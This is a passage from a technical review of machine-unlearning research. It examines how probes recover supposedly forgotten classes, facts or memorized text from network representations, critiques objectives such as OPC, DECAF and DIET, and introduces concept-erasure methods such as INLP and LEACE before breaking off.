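The other methods did change the representations. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB and NegGrad+ even scored below the retrained network, which scored 77% on the probe despite never having been trained on the class. On CIFAR-100 with one forgotten class, the retrained network scored 85%, higher than the original network's 75%, so a high score there is very weak evidence that the structure is still there. Tiny-ImageNet separates the networks much better, with all five unlearned networks scoring at least 54%, against 30% for the retrained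 one.

For the retrained network on Tiny-ImageNet, the nearest-centre rule beat the trained probe by 14 points. This is also odd, because the nearest-centre rule is itself linear, so the probe could have matched it. But training minimises the probe's average loss over all 200 classes, so the probe can do worse on some classes to do better on others. Its accuracy on the forgotten classes is therefore a lower bound on what a linear rule could achieve, and sometimes a loose one.

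*ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (Lee, 2025) similarly reports that linear probes on a different network, an All-CNN trained on CIFAR-10, still recovered the forgotten training data after unlearning with existing methods.

### Mapping back to the original network

Feature Mapping Recovery, a test by Jung and colleagues, uses the original network in place of labels. Let $h_0(x)$ be the original network's representation of a photograph and $h_u(x)$ the unlearned network's. The tester finds the matrix that best converts one into the other,

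$$W^* = \arg\min_W \sum_{x\in D}\lVert h_0(x) - W h_u(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is a set of photographs outside the forget set. The tester then converts the unlearned representations of the forget set and feeds them to the original head. In the experiments of Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *OPC*, an earlier version of the same work, finding $W^*$ took about six seconds.

The 2026 revision covers 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. According to its abstract, the recovered accuracy is "within a few percent" of the original network's, but its introduction gives a gap of 5–15%. The detailed results in the 2025 version help to reconcile these figures. In that version, the networks had to forget three of ten classes, and the original networks labelled over 99% of the forget set correctly.

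On CIFAR-10, the map brought accuracy on the forget set back to between 86.6% and 99.4% for eleven methods. Five came within four points of the original, and the other six fell short by 5 to 13 points. So the abstract's description fits about half of the methods, and the introduction's range fits the other half. On SVHN, the recovered accuracies ran from 91.6% to 99.4%. One of the highest was for gradient ascent, which had left forget-set accuracy at 73%, so the map had relatively little to reverse.

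This test can't be more powerful than an ideal linear probe, because feeding $W^*h_u$ to the original head gives the scores $W_0W^*h_u + b_0$, a linear function of $h_u$ that the probe could also use. In the 2025 experiments, Jung and colleagues also fitted a new linear head directly to the labels, and the results were almost identical. On CIFAR-10, both versions recovered 96% after SalUn and 87% after gradient ascent.

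The map lets a developer run the check without labels. Using the map isn't a realistic attack, because anyone with the original network already has the forgotten knowledge.

The tester also needs more data than "no access to the forgotten data" may suggest. In the 2025 version, $D$ was the validation set, which must have contained photographs of the forgotten classes other than those in the forget set. The new head labelled most airplanes correctly, and a least-squares head trained without any examples labelled "airplane" could hardly have done so, because every weight in its airplane row would be zero.

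Jung and colleagues conclude that current methods apply an "invertible linear distortion" to representations that are otherwise intact. The accuracy figures don't support a claim this strong. The map can label an airplane correctly just by putting its vector closer to the airplane cluster than to the other nine, even if it loses most other information about the photograph. The retrained network, which no unlearning method had distorted, also recovered 70% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on SVHN.

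They also report that a generic decoder can reconstruct images from the recovered representations. This suggests that the representations retain more than the class, because a class label doesn't determine the pixels of a particular photograph. But a network can encode a photograph well without having trained on it. In the 2025 version, a different reconstruction attack, which gave the attacker the true gradient for the image, worked on the retrained network too.

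These tests don't help much when the forget set is a random selection of photographs, because a probe for "airplane" doesn't show whether the network retains information about a particular photograph of one. When Jung and colleagues used a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set as the forget set, a network retrained without those photographs still labelled 91% of them correctly, because it had learned the same classes from the other 90%.

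### Probes that write out the answer

Language models usually have to forget facts or passages, and there is no fixed list of classes for a probe to choose from. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore train a separate head for each layer. Each of these *generative probes* turns the layer's vectors into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and starts as a copy of the unlearned model's own head. For a question with answer tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, training minimises

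$$-\log p_\ell(a_1) - \log p_\ell(a_2) - \cdots,$$

where $p_\ell(a_t)$ is the probability that the probe at layer $\ell$ gives to token $a_t$ after the question and the earlier answer tokens. The rest of the model stays frozen. They train on 80% of the forget questions and test on the remaining 20%, where the probe has to write its own answers.

They ran this on three benchmarks:

- On TOFU, the questions concern 20 fictitious authors, and a separate language model checks whether each generated answer implies the correct one.
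- On the news part of MUSE, the probe has to continue 100 articles and answer 100 questions with short keyword answers.
- On the biology part of WMDP, they turned the multiple-choice questions into open questions, and a language model graded the answers.

The news articles give the clearest result for models that had passed an output test. After unlearning with NPO or either of two more robust variants, SURE and SAM, the models reproduced almost none of the text, scoring 0.3 or less compared with 56.3 for the original model. Probes still recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. On WMDP, outputs from three methods were graded at nearly zero, but probes again recovered substantial material.

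The results on TOFU and the news questions are harder to interpret because the models had not forgotten much. The original model scored 63.7 on the news questions, and the unlearned models still scored between 39 and 53. Probes on the final layers did better than the models' outputs, but this shows only that an imperfectly unlearned model encodes more knowledge than appears in its outputs.

How much knowledge seems to remain after RMU depends heavily on the choice of probe. The RMU model answered only 31.2% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly, against 42.5% for NPO and 25% for guessing, and Li and colleagues found little information about the right option when they applied linear probes to the hidden layers of an RMU model. Yet, as the previous section mentioned, the generative probes recovered more from RMU than from NPO.

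Reisizadeh and colleagues explain this by the fact that a multiple-choice probe reads one position to pick one of four options, so a method can defeat it by scrambling the ranking of a few tokens there. A generative probe reads a new vector for each token of its answer. It can use any surviving link between the question and the relevant technical terms, and an incomplete answer still receives partial credit.

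This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes several things at once, including the form of the questions, the scoring and the amount of training. The evidence would be more convincing if both kinds of probe were trained on the same questions.

The larger problem is the probe's capacity. A head for LLaMA2-7B has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, and for the news questions it learns from about 80 examples. Testing on separate questions rules out simple memorization, but the probe can still learn things in training that help it answer the test questions. If the TOFU split was by question rather than by author, the probe was trained on most of each author's 20 questions and could use what it learned from them to answer the rest.

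Reisizadeh and colleagues report no probe results for a model that never saw the forget set, even though TOFU and MUSE both provide such a model. Without that control, it is impossible to tell how much of the probe's score comes from the unlearned model and how much from the probe's own training.

One of their examples, a question from the news set about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, illustrates the difficulty. Three unlearned models output 2004, 2001 and 2000, while probes at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005, for all three. But the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, so LLaMA2-7B might well have learned the year long before it was trained on the article.

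### A probe for memorization itself

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by training a probe to distinguish passages that a model has memorized from passages that it has not, then testing the probe on a pair it was not trained on. If the probe succeeds, it must have found something that memorized passages have in common.

They begin with texts that the model can recite, such as the MIT software licence, which contains the words "Permission is hereby granted". For each, they write an unmemorized control text in the same style. The control for the MIT licence begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". They put 24 neutral openings in front of every text and record the model's representation of the text's last token at each layer.

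With seven pairs, the probe trains on six and is tested on the 48 versions of the seventh. Each pair is held out once, and the results are averaged. This leave-one-out design is essential with so little data. Pythia-70M, the smallest pretrained model in the study, has 512-dimensional representations, and a linear rule in 512 dimensions can fit any labelling of up to 513 points in general position. Six pairs give only 288 points, so a perfect score on the training data would not be evidence that the structure is still there.

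Rupa and Andy compare the result with two baselines, or nulls. For one, they shuffle the training labels, which gives accuracy near 50%. For the other, they write a second control for each text and run the whole procedure on the two sets of controls. The model has memorized neither, so this measures how easily a probe can separate two paraphrases for reasons unrelated to memory. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, the answer is about 80%. The *memorization-specific gap* at layer $d$ subtracts this from the main result:

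$$g_d = \text{accuracy}_{\text{memorized vs control}}(d) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control vs control}}(d)$$

The gap averaged +0.35 across layers for Pythia-70M, +0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and +0.30 for Mistral-7B. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, for instance, the probe classified 99% of the held-out versions correctly, compared with 46% for the two sets of controls.

A Pythia-70M with random weights, which cannot have memorized anything, still has an average gap of +0.188. The trained model's average on the same seven texts is +0.323, so more than half of it doesn't come from memory. Rupa and Andy point out that the random network's gap is largest in the first layer and slightly negative in the sixth and last, while the trained model's peaks at +0.643 in the fourth layer and is still +0.241 in the sixth. The gap in the later layers is therefore much better evidence of memorization than the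 average.

The random network's score probably reflects wording. Even random layers give different vectors to different words, and the probe can use any difference that recurs across pairs. The second baseline should remove such differences but may not remove all. For example, the second control for the MIT licence begins "Authorization is hereby withheld", so both controls are refusals while the memorized text grants permission. A probe that had learned to separate permission from refusal would do well on the memorized text, and comparing the two controls would not reveal this.

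A larger test partly addresses this worry. Rupa and Andy took 30 passages from Pythia's training data that the model could reproduce with 98% of tokens correct, and compared them with other documents from the same data that it reproduced poorly. The gap peaked at +0.413. These controls were not written by hand, so they have no systematic refusals. However, their text might be more or less predictable than the memorized passages, and 28 of the 30 memorized passages come from GitHub.

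To see what unlearning does to this signal, Rupa and Andy built a small transformer with about 810,000 weights and trained it to recite one secret sentence. They then applied five published methods: gradient ascent, NPO, a simplified variant of NPO, RMU, and training the model to reply that it doesn't know. Every method except gradient ascent stopped the recitation, but the probe still scored 1.000 after every one.

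That perfect score is much less impressive than it looks. The single secret provides only one memorized text, so the probe can't be tested on another and can succeed by detecting that text's words. Rupa and Andy acknowledge in an appendix that a single-secret probe is "saturated by construction".

In a version with nine secrets, a student model was trained to imitate a teacher that had never memorized them. The student's probability of reciting the secrets fell to about 0.00003, but the probe scored 0.922 on the student and only 0.661 on the teacher. Because the teacher serves as a control, this is better evidence that the student kept something that a model without the secrets lacks.

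On Pythia-70M, the evidence is weak again. In the last layer, the probe scored 0.929 (13 of 14 texts) before unlearning and the same after gradient ascent, NPO and the "don't know" method. After RMU it scored 0.857 (12 of 14), so RMU's apparent effect is a difference of one text. Rupa and Andy also shuffled the labels 200 times and took the best score across five layers each time. The 95th percentile of these best scores was also 0.929. (They score a probe that is nearly always wrong as highly as one that is nearly always right, since anyone can reverse its answers.) RMU had also barely reduced recitation, and gradient ascent had ruined the model.

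It is also unclear how the signal could be used. Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, and the gap at that layer fell from +0.643 to +0.161, but the model still recited the texts almost as well as before. They take this as evidence that output tests miss something in the representation, which seems right. But it also means that the signal is largely separate from whatever lets the model reproduce the text, so the signal might remain for a passage the model can no longer recite.

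### When the probe learns the answer itself

A probe trained on labelled examples of the forgotten material may learn the material from those examples. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) raises this objection to both prototypes and linear probes. Given photographs labelled "airplane", a probe can build a new boundary around airplanes even if unlearning left little structure behind. The network only has to give airplanes somewhat different vectors from other things, and a network trained on birds, ships and trucks will probably do that anyway.

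Their alternative fits the probe without photographs. They draw random vectors with as many entries as the network's representations and pass them to the head. For each retained class, they use the vectors that the head assigns to it most confidently as examples. They relabel those it classifies least confidently as the forgotten class. Then they retrain only the head on this artificial data and test it on real photographs.

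The low-confidence vectors lie near the boundaries between retained classes, and Dehghani and colleagues don't assume that they resemble real airplanes. They prove that, to a first approximation, a training step on these vectors raises the forgotten class's score relative to the other classes if

$$\langle \mu_{\text{artificial}}, \mu_{\text{real}}\rangle > 0,$$

where the two vectors are the average artificial example and the average representation of a real photograph from the forgotten class. The condition covers only one step and ignores the artificial examples of retained classes, so it doesn't guarantee that the full procedure will work.

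It recovered a substantial part of the forgotten class for several unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This removes the worry about labelled photographs, but a control is still needed. Dehghani and colleagues found that networks are much less confident about photographs of the forgotten class than about retained photographs that they label correctly. A head that learns to associate low confidence with the missing class could therefore recognise that class even in a network that had never seen it. So they subtract the score of a network retrained without the class, and only some of the methods remain above zero.

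A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because another probe may succeed on the same representations. Gao and colleagues also tested a method that projects out the forgotten class's main directions. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-centre rule identified only 35% of the class afterwards, while a linear probe on the same layer identified 62%. Linear probes can also miss structure. Suppose one class has representations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to the origin, and no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so a probe that can compute this product can classify all four points correctly.

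All of these image tests also read only the last hidden layer, so they could miss a class that still forms a cluster one block earlier.

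## How can an objective collapse or scatter what the network has grouped together?

A probe or clustering test detects a forgotten class when its representations differ from those of other classes. An objective can collapse the forget set onto a single point, which removes the differences among forgotten photographs, or scatter it among the retained classes, which removes the differences between forgotten photographs and the rest.

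### Pulling the forget set to the origin

In One-Point Contraction (OPC), Jung and colleagues use the origin as the point of collapse. Networks tend to give short vectors to inputs unlike their training data. When Jung and colleagues retrained a classifier without three of its ten classes, for example, photographs of the missing classes got shorter representations and less confident outputs than the others. OPC pushes in the same direction, with the loss

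$$L_{\text{OPC}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert s(x)\rVert_2 ,$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label and $s(x)$ is the vector of class scores.

Small scores force the network to be unsure, because they leave only small gaps between the classes. Among all score vectors of length $r$, the most confident has one high score and $C-1$ equal low ones, with a gap of $v = r\sqrt{C/(C-1)}$ between them. Jung and colleagues prove that this vector gives the lowest possible entropy, a measure of the output's uncertainty:

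$$H_{\min} = \log(C-1+e^{v}) - \frac{v\,e^{v}}{C-1+e^{v}}$$

With ten classes and $r=1$, the entropy is at least 2.22 nats, compared with 2.30 for a uniform guess. No class can have a probability above 24%, and at $r=0.1$ that limit falls to 11%.

OPC aims to contract representations, but its loss acts on the scores. Jung and colleagues argue that contracting either should work, because the head can stretch a vector only by a limited factor. That limit ensures only that a short representation gives small scores, apart from the offsets. A long representation can also give small scores if it lies in directions that the head ignores, and OPC's loss, like other losses on the output, does not directly change the representation in those directions.

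Changing the head alone can also lower accuracy on forgotten classes, as in the experiments on class offsets. When Jung and colleagues refitted only the head, setting the target for every score on forgotten photographs to zero, accuracy on the three forgotten CIFAR-10 classes fell to 0.4%.

But when Jung and colleagues trained the whole network on the OPC loss, the representations did change. They measured this with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of representations have the same arrangement, by comparing networks before and after unlearning. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes, OPC scored 0.10, the retrained network 0.54, and the other unlearning methods between 0.62 and 0.90. Since this measure ignores uniform rescaling, OPC must have done more than shrink the cluster.

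### Why shrinking a cluster does not erase it

Suppose a network has to forget airplanes and birds. It represents an airplane photograph as (10, 4) and a bird photograph as (10, −4), and its head computes the airplane score as the sum of the coordinates and the bird score as their difference. The airplane photograph scores 14 for airplane and 6 for bird, which gives airplane a probability of 99.97%.

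If unlearning multiplies both vectors by 0.01, the scores for the airplane photograph become 0.14 and 0.06. The predicted probability of airplane drops to 52%, but airplane still ranks first. A probe that checks the sign of the second coordinate works as well as before. In general, any rule $\langle w,h\rangle > b$ that separated two groups still separates them after scaling if the threshold is changed to $0.01b$.

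How well two classes can be separated depends on the distance $d$ between their centres relative to the spread $\sigma$ around each centre. For two round Gaussian clusters of equal size, the best linear rule has an error rate of $\Phi(-d/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=8$ and $\sigma=1$, the error rate is about 0.003%, and it stays the same if both numbers shrink a hundredfold. If $d$ shrinks to 0.08 while $\sigma$ stays at 1, the error rate rises to 48%. To erase the distinction, training has to shrink the distance between classes by a larger factor than the spread within them.

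A linear probe trained for a fixed number of steps might fail on perfectly separable clusters if the representations are very short vectors. The gradient for the probe's weights is proportional to the representation, and so is the effect of those weights on the score. If the vectors are a hundred times shorter, each training step changes the scores about 10,000 times less. A tester can avoid this by rescaling the representations first or solving for the probe exactly.

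### What a new head recovers after collapse

Jung and colleagues did find an exact solution, by least squares. They applied the two tools from the previous section, Feature Mapping Recovery and a new linear head, to OPC as well. The table shows the percentage of the forget set that was labelled correctly with each tool. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks had to forget three of ten classes, and the Tiny-ImageNet network, a vision transformer, had to forget 20 of 200.

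| Network | CIFAR-10: mapping | New head | SVHN: mapping | New head | Tiny-ImageNet: mapping | New head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 96.1 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 84.5 | 91.3 |
| Retrained | 70.3 | 72.0 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| OPC | 45.0 | 33.3 | 51.3 | 47.2 | 33.0 | 31.8 |
| Same label for all | 33.3 | 33.3 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The last row shows the accuracy of labelling every forgotten image as the most common forgotten class. This is one third on CIFAR-10, where the three forgotten classes are equally large, and 47.2% on SVHN, where the digit 1 is the most common of the forgotten digits 0, 1 and 2.

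The new head's results for OPC match this row almost exactly on both datasets. The head apparently separated forgotten photographs from retained ones, but gave the forgotten ones all one label because it could not distinguish their classes. It still labelled 99% of the retained training photographs correctly. Before fitting the CIFAR-10 head, Jung and colleagues normalised the representations, presumably to length one. If so, the three classes had merged in direction as well as length.

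This is strong evidence of collapse, and it holds for new photographs too. The CIFAR-10 head scored 31.6% on the forgotten classes in the test set. The mapping did somewhat better than a single label would, so some differences among the classes survived.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the collapse was far from complete. Giving every photograph the same label would get only 5% right, but both tools identified about a third of them, even though the network's own outputs were right for only 0.7% of the forget set. OPC still did much better than retraining or SalUn.

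The same result shows that gathering the forgotten classes at the origin hides which of them a photograph belongs to, but not that it belongs to one of them. If a developer removes only airplanes, a head that labels everything at the origin "airplane" recovers the whole class. The 2025 version of the paper does not test this case, because all its class-removal experiments removed several classes at once. The experiments also kept the layers below the head frozen during recovery, so they do not show how quickly fine-tuning the whole network would separate the classes again.

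### Scattering through the output

DECAF, by Le and colleagues, is meant to break up the cluster and mix its members with the retained classes. It trains on the forget set alone, for cases where the developer no longer has the other data. It first adds Gaussian noise to the pixels of each forgotten photograph, then minimises

$$L_{\text{DECAF}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_{i,y_i} - \lambda H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i .$$

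Here $p_i$ is the vector of output probabilities for photograph $i$, $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability of its correct label, $H$ is entropy, and $\lambda$ is a weight. Le and colleagues expect the noise to loosen the cluster. The first term lowers the network's confidence in the correct label, and the entropy term is supposed to stop the photographs from regrouping inside one retained class.

The entropy term uses the average prediction over the batch, so it doesn't require the output for any single photograph to be uncertain. Suppose the batch contains nine airplane photographs. If the network confidently assigns each to a different retained class, the correct label has a probability of zero and the average prediction is uniform over the nine retained classes. Both quantities are the same if the network instead gives every photograph the same output, with a probability of one ninth for each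 retained class. In that case all nine representations could lie on a single point, so the loss has the same value for perfect scattering and complete collapse.

In Le and colleagues' experiment, DECAF reduced accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class to 0.10% and kept accuracy on the other nine at 79.4%, compared with 77.3% for retraining. DECAF took under ten seconds, while retraining took more than 18 minutes. This is impressive for a quick way to suppress a class without retain data, since gradient ascent on the same data badly damaged the rest of the network.

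The evidence for scattering is much weaker. It comes from one class and one ResNet-18, and in the previous section's clustering test, the silhouette scores of safe and unsafe methods differed by a few thousandths. DECAF's representations also formed clearer clusters than the retrained network's (a silhouette score of 0.185 with nine clusters, compared with 0.106).

Le and colleagues also tested the objective with parts removed, but they give no clustering scores for these variants, so it isn't clear whether any of the three parts scatters the representations. Without the entropy term, accuracy on the forgotten class stayed at 0.10% and accuracy on the retained classes rose to 80.2%. But a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a photograph was in the training data, became more successful, with its score rising from 58.4 to 63.1.

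### Moving pictures towards the wrong neighbours

An objective can also specify a target for each forgotten representation. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning* (Udupa, Harandi and colleagues, 2026) does this to remove a visual domain, meaning a style such as sketch or clipart. Its example is a self-driving car that must recognise real cars but not cars drawn on roadside advertisements.

They work with CLIP, a type of model that encodes pictures and phrases as vectors in a shared space. It labels a picture by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. To forget sketches, the model should fail to recognise a dog in a sketch but still recognise one in a photograph. It should also fail on sketches of objects missing from its unlearning examples, because developers can't collect sketches of every object.

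Their loss, Targeted Manifold Scattering, has two parts. Let $z_f$ be the representation of a picture in the forgotten style, $z_r$ that of a picture in a retained style, and $s$ cosine similarity. Then

$$L_{\text{confuse}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\max_{z_r:\,y_r\ne y_f} s(z_f,z_r) - m_c\big)\Big)\right],$$

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(s(z_r,z_r^{+}) - s(z_r,z_f) - m_k\big)\Big)\right],$$

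where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ sets its steepness and $m_c$ and $m_k$ are margins. For a sketch of a dog, the confusion loss finds the most similar retained picture of anything other than a dog, perhaps a photograph of a cat, and pulls the sketch towards it. In the second loss, $z_r^+$ is another retained picture of the same object as $z_r$, and $z_f$ shows that object in the forgotten style. This loss makes two dog photographs more similar to each other than either is to the sketch.

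Udupa and colleagues add these terms to ordinary training on the retained styles and gradient ascent on the forgotten one. They also restrict which weights can change. For each weight $i$, they average the squared gradient over the forgotten style, $F_f(i)$, and over the retained styles, $F_r(i)$, and update the weight only if

$$\frac{F_f(i)-F_r(i)}{F_f(i)+F_r(i)} > 0.3 .$$

This holds when the average for the forgotten style is at least 1.86 times the average for the others.

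The next table gives their results on a version of DomainNet with 126 kinds of object in four styles. Each column gives the share of these kinds that appeared in the unlearning examples, and the accuracies cover all 126. ADU is an earlier method that tunes prompts to push the two groups of styles apart. Masked gradient ascent is their procedure without the scattering terms.

| Method | 25%: forgotten style | Retained styles | 50%: forgotten style | Retained styles | 100%: forgotten style | Retained styles |
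|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADU | 14.6 | 24.5 | 19.7 | 49.3 | 27.9 | 81.5 |
| Masked gradient ascent | 55.6 | 77.7 | 28.0 | 77.1 | 18.0 | 77.8 |
| Targeted Manifold Scattering | 34.0 | 75.0 | 20.1 | 75.4 | 14.4 | 76.8 |

The scattering terms help most when the examples cover few kinds of object. When the examples cover a quarter of the kinds, the terms lower accuracy by a further 22 points on the forgotten style and by less than three points on the retained styles. The method still needs a reasonable variety of examples. PACS, another dataset, has only seven kinds of object, and when the examples covered a quarter of those, the model still recognised 76% of pictures in the forgotten style.

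The mask did not fully preserve other knowledge in Udupa and colleagues' experiments, although they say it is mathematically guaranteed to do so. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photographs, fell from 63.4% to 57.3% after the model forgot clipart and to about 49% after it forgot paintings or sketches. Weights below the threshold stay fixed, but changing those above it can still affect other pictures.

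The pictures also may not scatter. The confusion loss sends each one to its nearest wrong neighbour, and sketches of dogs that start close together probably have similar neighbours. They could all move into the region for cats and remain a tight group, which is the kind of relocation that Udupa and colleagues criticise in earlier methods. Accuracy falls whether the pictures scatter or move together, so a probe would be needed to tell which happened.

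### Pushing embeddings towards infinity

Kunananthaseelan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DIET*, also move pictures towards the wrong classes, but in hyperbolic space. They map each CLIP image vector $x$ into a ball of radius one:

$$z = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{2}\right)\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

In this geometry, distances grow so quickly near the surface of the ball that the surface is infinitely far from every point inside. Kunananthaseelan and colleagues hypothesise that an embedding pushed to infinity has negligible influence on the model.

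An infinite distance can't serve as a loss, so they use the Busemann function, which stays finite inside the ball and measures how far a point has moved towards a target $p$ on its surface:

$$\delta_p(z) = \log\frac{\lVert p-z\rVert^2}{1-\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

If $u$ is the length of the original vector $x$ and $\theta$ is its angle to $p$, substituting the map into this formula gives

$$\delta_p = \log\left(\cosh u - \cos\theta\,\sinh u\right).$$

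For a vector pointing straight at $p$, this is $-u$. Training can therefore lower the loss by turning the vector towards $p$ and then making it longer.

CLIP compares pictures with phrases by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so moving an embedding towards infinity can affect its label only by changing its direction. Kunananthaseelan and colleagues also cap the embeddings' length to keep training stable, so they never reach infinity. The hyperbolic geometry may provide a useful training signal, but the explanation about vanishing influence doesn't fit how the model assigns labels.

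The paper's own ablation also supports this. DIET takes its targets from the names of retained classes. The text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a leonberger" into a vector, which DIET then moves almost to the surface of the ball. Replacing these targets with random points at the boundary made forgetting worse. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 17.8% instead of 3.5% on a dataset of pets, and 51.9% instead of 16.1% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. Random targets are just as close to infinity, so the direction must matter.

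DIET chooses targets by optimal transport, a method for finding the best overall match between two groups. It compares every forgotten picture in a batch with every target, then assigns targets to the whole batch at once. A further loss keeps each picture away from the targets it was not assigned. Without optimal transport, accuracy on the forgotten Caltech101 class was 31.2%.

Averaged over four datasets of flowers, pets, cars and food, DIET reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 79.1% to 8.1%, while test accuracy fell from 77.8% to 69.0%. It used 16 pictures of each forgotten class and none of the retained classes. GS-LoRA, which does use pictures of the retained classes, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.1%, with a test accuracy of 71.8%. Without those pictures, its test accuracy dropped to 1.7%, so the class names that DIET uses are a useful substitute for them.

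After DIET removed the Shiba Inu class, the average similarity between pictures of these dogs and their own label fell by only 0.1, which is enough for another label to rank first but leaves much of the original link in place. Kunananthaseelan and colleagues acknowledge that DIET only weakens this link, and they advise against relying on the method where the law or ethics requires complete separation.

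### Setting the distance from a local model of the geometry

Any method that moves a representation also needs a rule for how far to move it. A common choice is a triplet loss,

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big),$$

which pulls an anchor $a$ towards a positive example $p$ and away from a negative example $n$ until the two distances differ by at least the margin $m$. If $m$ is too small, the old cluster may survive. If it is too large, the forgotten representations may end up in a region of their own, where a probe can easily find them.

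*Approximate Machine Unlearning through Manifold Representation Forgetting Guided by Self Mode Connectivity* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the margin to each unlearning request. Its method, ManiF-SMC, treats the representations as lying near a manifold, a curved surface inside the larger space. It quickly rebuilds the part of this surface around the forgotten examples and uses the result to set the margins.

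The rebuilding step draws on mode connectivity. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) describes this as the finding that a smooth, low-loss path through the space of possible weights often connects independently trained networks. The networks along such a path all perform well and take little computation to produce, so they are a plausible guide to where representations could lie without damaging the model.

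Wang and colleagues tested ManiF-SMC on four datasets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST, and found it about as effective as the best existing approximate methods. Its objective has the advantage of working entirely on representations and depending less on labels. Unlike OPC's and DECAF's losses, it cannot be minimized by changing the head alone. But matching the effectiveness of other methods doesn't show that forgotten material is harder to recover. Cheng and Amiri also found that networks in the same low-loss region can differ substantially on measures of privacy, which is a reason for caution about using the geometry of weights as a guide.

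### Classes, individual photographs and styles

Collapse has the best evidence for forgetting several classes at once, if it is acceptable that someone can tell a photograph belongs to the forgotten group. When only one class is forgotten, identifying the group also identifies the class, so scattering is the better aim. To succeed, a method would have to mix airplane photographs so thoroughly with those of birds, ships and trucks that a probe trained on labelled airplanes could not find them. DECAF and DIET both stop the network from predicting the forgotten class, but neither study shows that such a probe would fail.

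Collapse is a poor way to forget individual images chosen at random. Jung and colleagues used OPC to forget a random 10% of the SVHN training images. Afterwards, the network correctly labelled only 7.5% of them, but 92.6% of new images. A random sample contains the same kinds of digits as the test set, so the network can fail on these images only by recognising them individually. OPC training has therefore made it more sensitive to their identity.

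This creates a privacy problem, because someone could guess that an image belongs to the forget set whenever the network misclassifies it. This rule would catch 92.5% of the forgotten images and wrongly flag only 7.4% of new ones. It would be almost useless on the retrained network, which labelled 92.9% of the forget set correctly. Jung and colleagues report a membership attack that scored only slightly higher on OPC than on the retrained network (0.607 against 0.583), but that attack evidently didn't use this difference.

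On CIFAR-10 the effect was much smaller. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs was 84.2% after OPC and 90.8% after retraining. Jung and colleagues gave the forget loss a quarter of the weight it had on SVHN. They also trained on randomly cropped and flipped photographs, which probably made individual ones harder to single out. If a person wants their photograph removed, the network should treat it like any new photograph of the same kind, and neither an empty output nor a wrong label achieves that.

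A visual style is a different case because the network has to detect the style to treat pictures in that style differently, so the layers that make this distinction must keep some trace of "this is a sketch". In the self-driving example, that trace is harmless and perhaps useful, since the aim is to stop the car from reacting to a drawing, not to hide that it is a drawing.

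## When can a concept be projected out with a guarantee?

*Concept erasure* edits a representation so that nobody can read a given attribute from it, such as the gender of the person a text describes, and tries to leave everything else intact. Research on concept erasure provides a proof that linear probes will fail, a guarantee that neither collapsing nor scattering the forget set offers.

### Removing one direction at a time

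Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, starts by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute. If $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, INLP removes each representation's component along it:

$$x \mapsto x - \frac{\langle w,x\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

The old classifier now gives every input the same score, but another classifier may still detect the attribute in the remaining directions. INLP therefore trains a new classifier, removes its direction too, and repeats (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*). Each round removes a dimension, along with any useful information stored there.

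For an attribute with two values, removing a single direction is enough to stop linear probes, provided it is the right one. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out which direction that is. Let $X$ be the representation and $Z$ the class label, and let a linear probe compute scores $b + Ax$. They call $X$ *linearly guarded* if no such probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant $b$, for any loss that is convex in the scores, such as cross-entropy. Their theorem is that this holds exactly when the class means coincide:

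$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

Equal class means are enough because, under a convex loss, they prevent any linear probe from doing better than giving every input the same score. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. Because the probe is linear, that average score is the score of the class mean, which is the same for every class when the means are equal.

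For the converse, start from the best constant probe and consider a small change in its weights for class $i$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$P(Z=i)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]\big),$$

so unless the means coincide, some change lowers the loss.

This also explains why INLP needs several rounds. Removing $w$ makes two class means equal only if $w$ is parallel to the difference between them. A trained classifier's weights usually aren't, because they also depend on how the data varies in each direction.

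### The LEACE map

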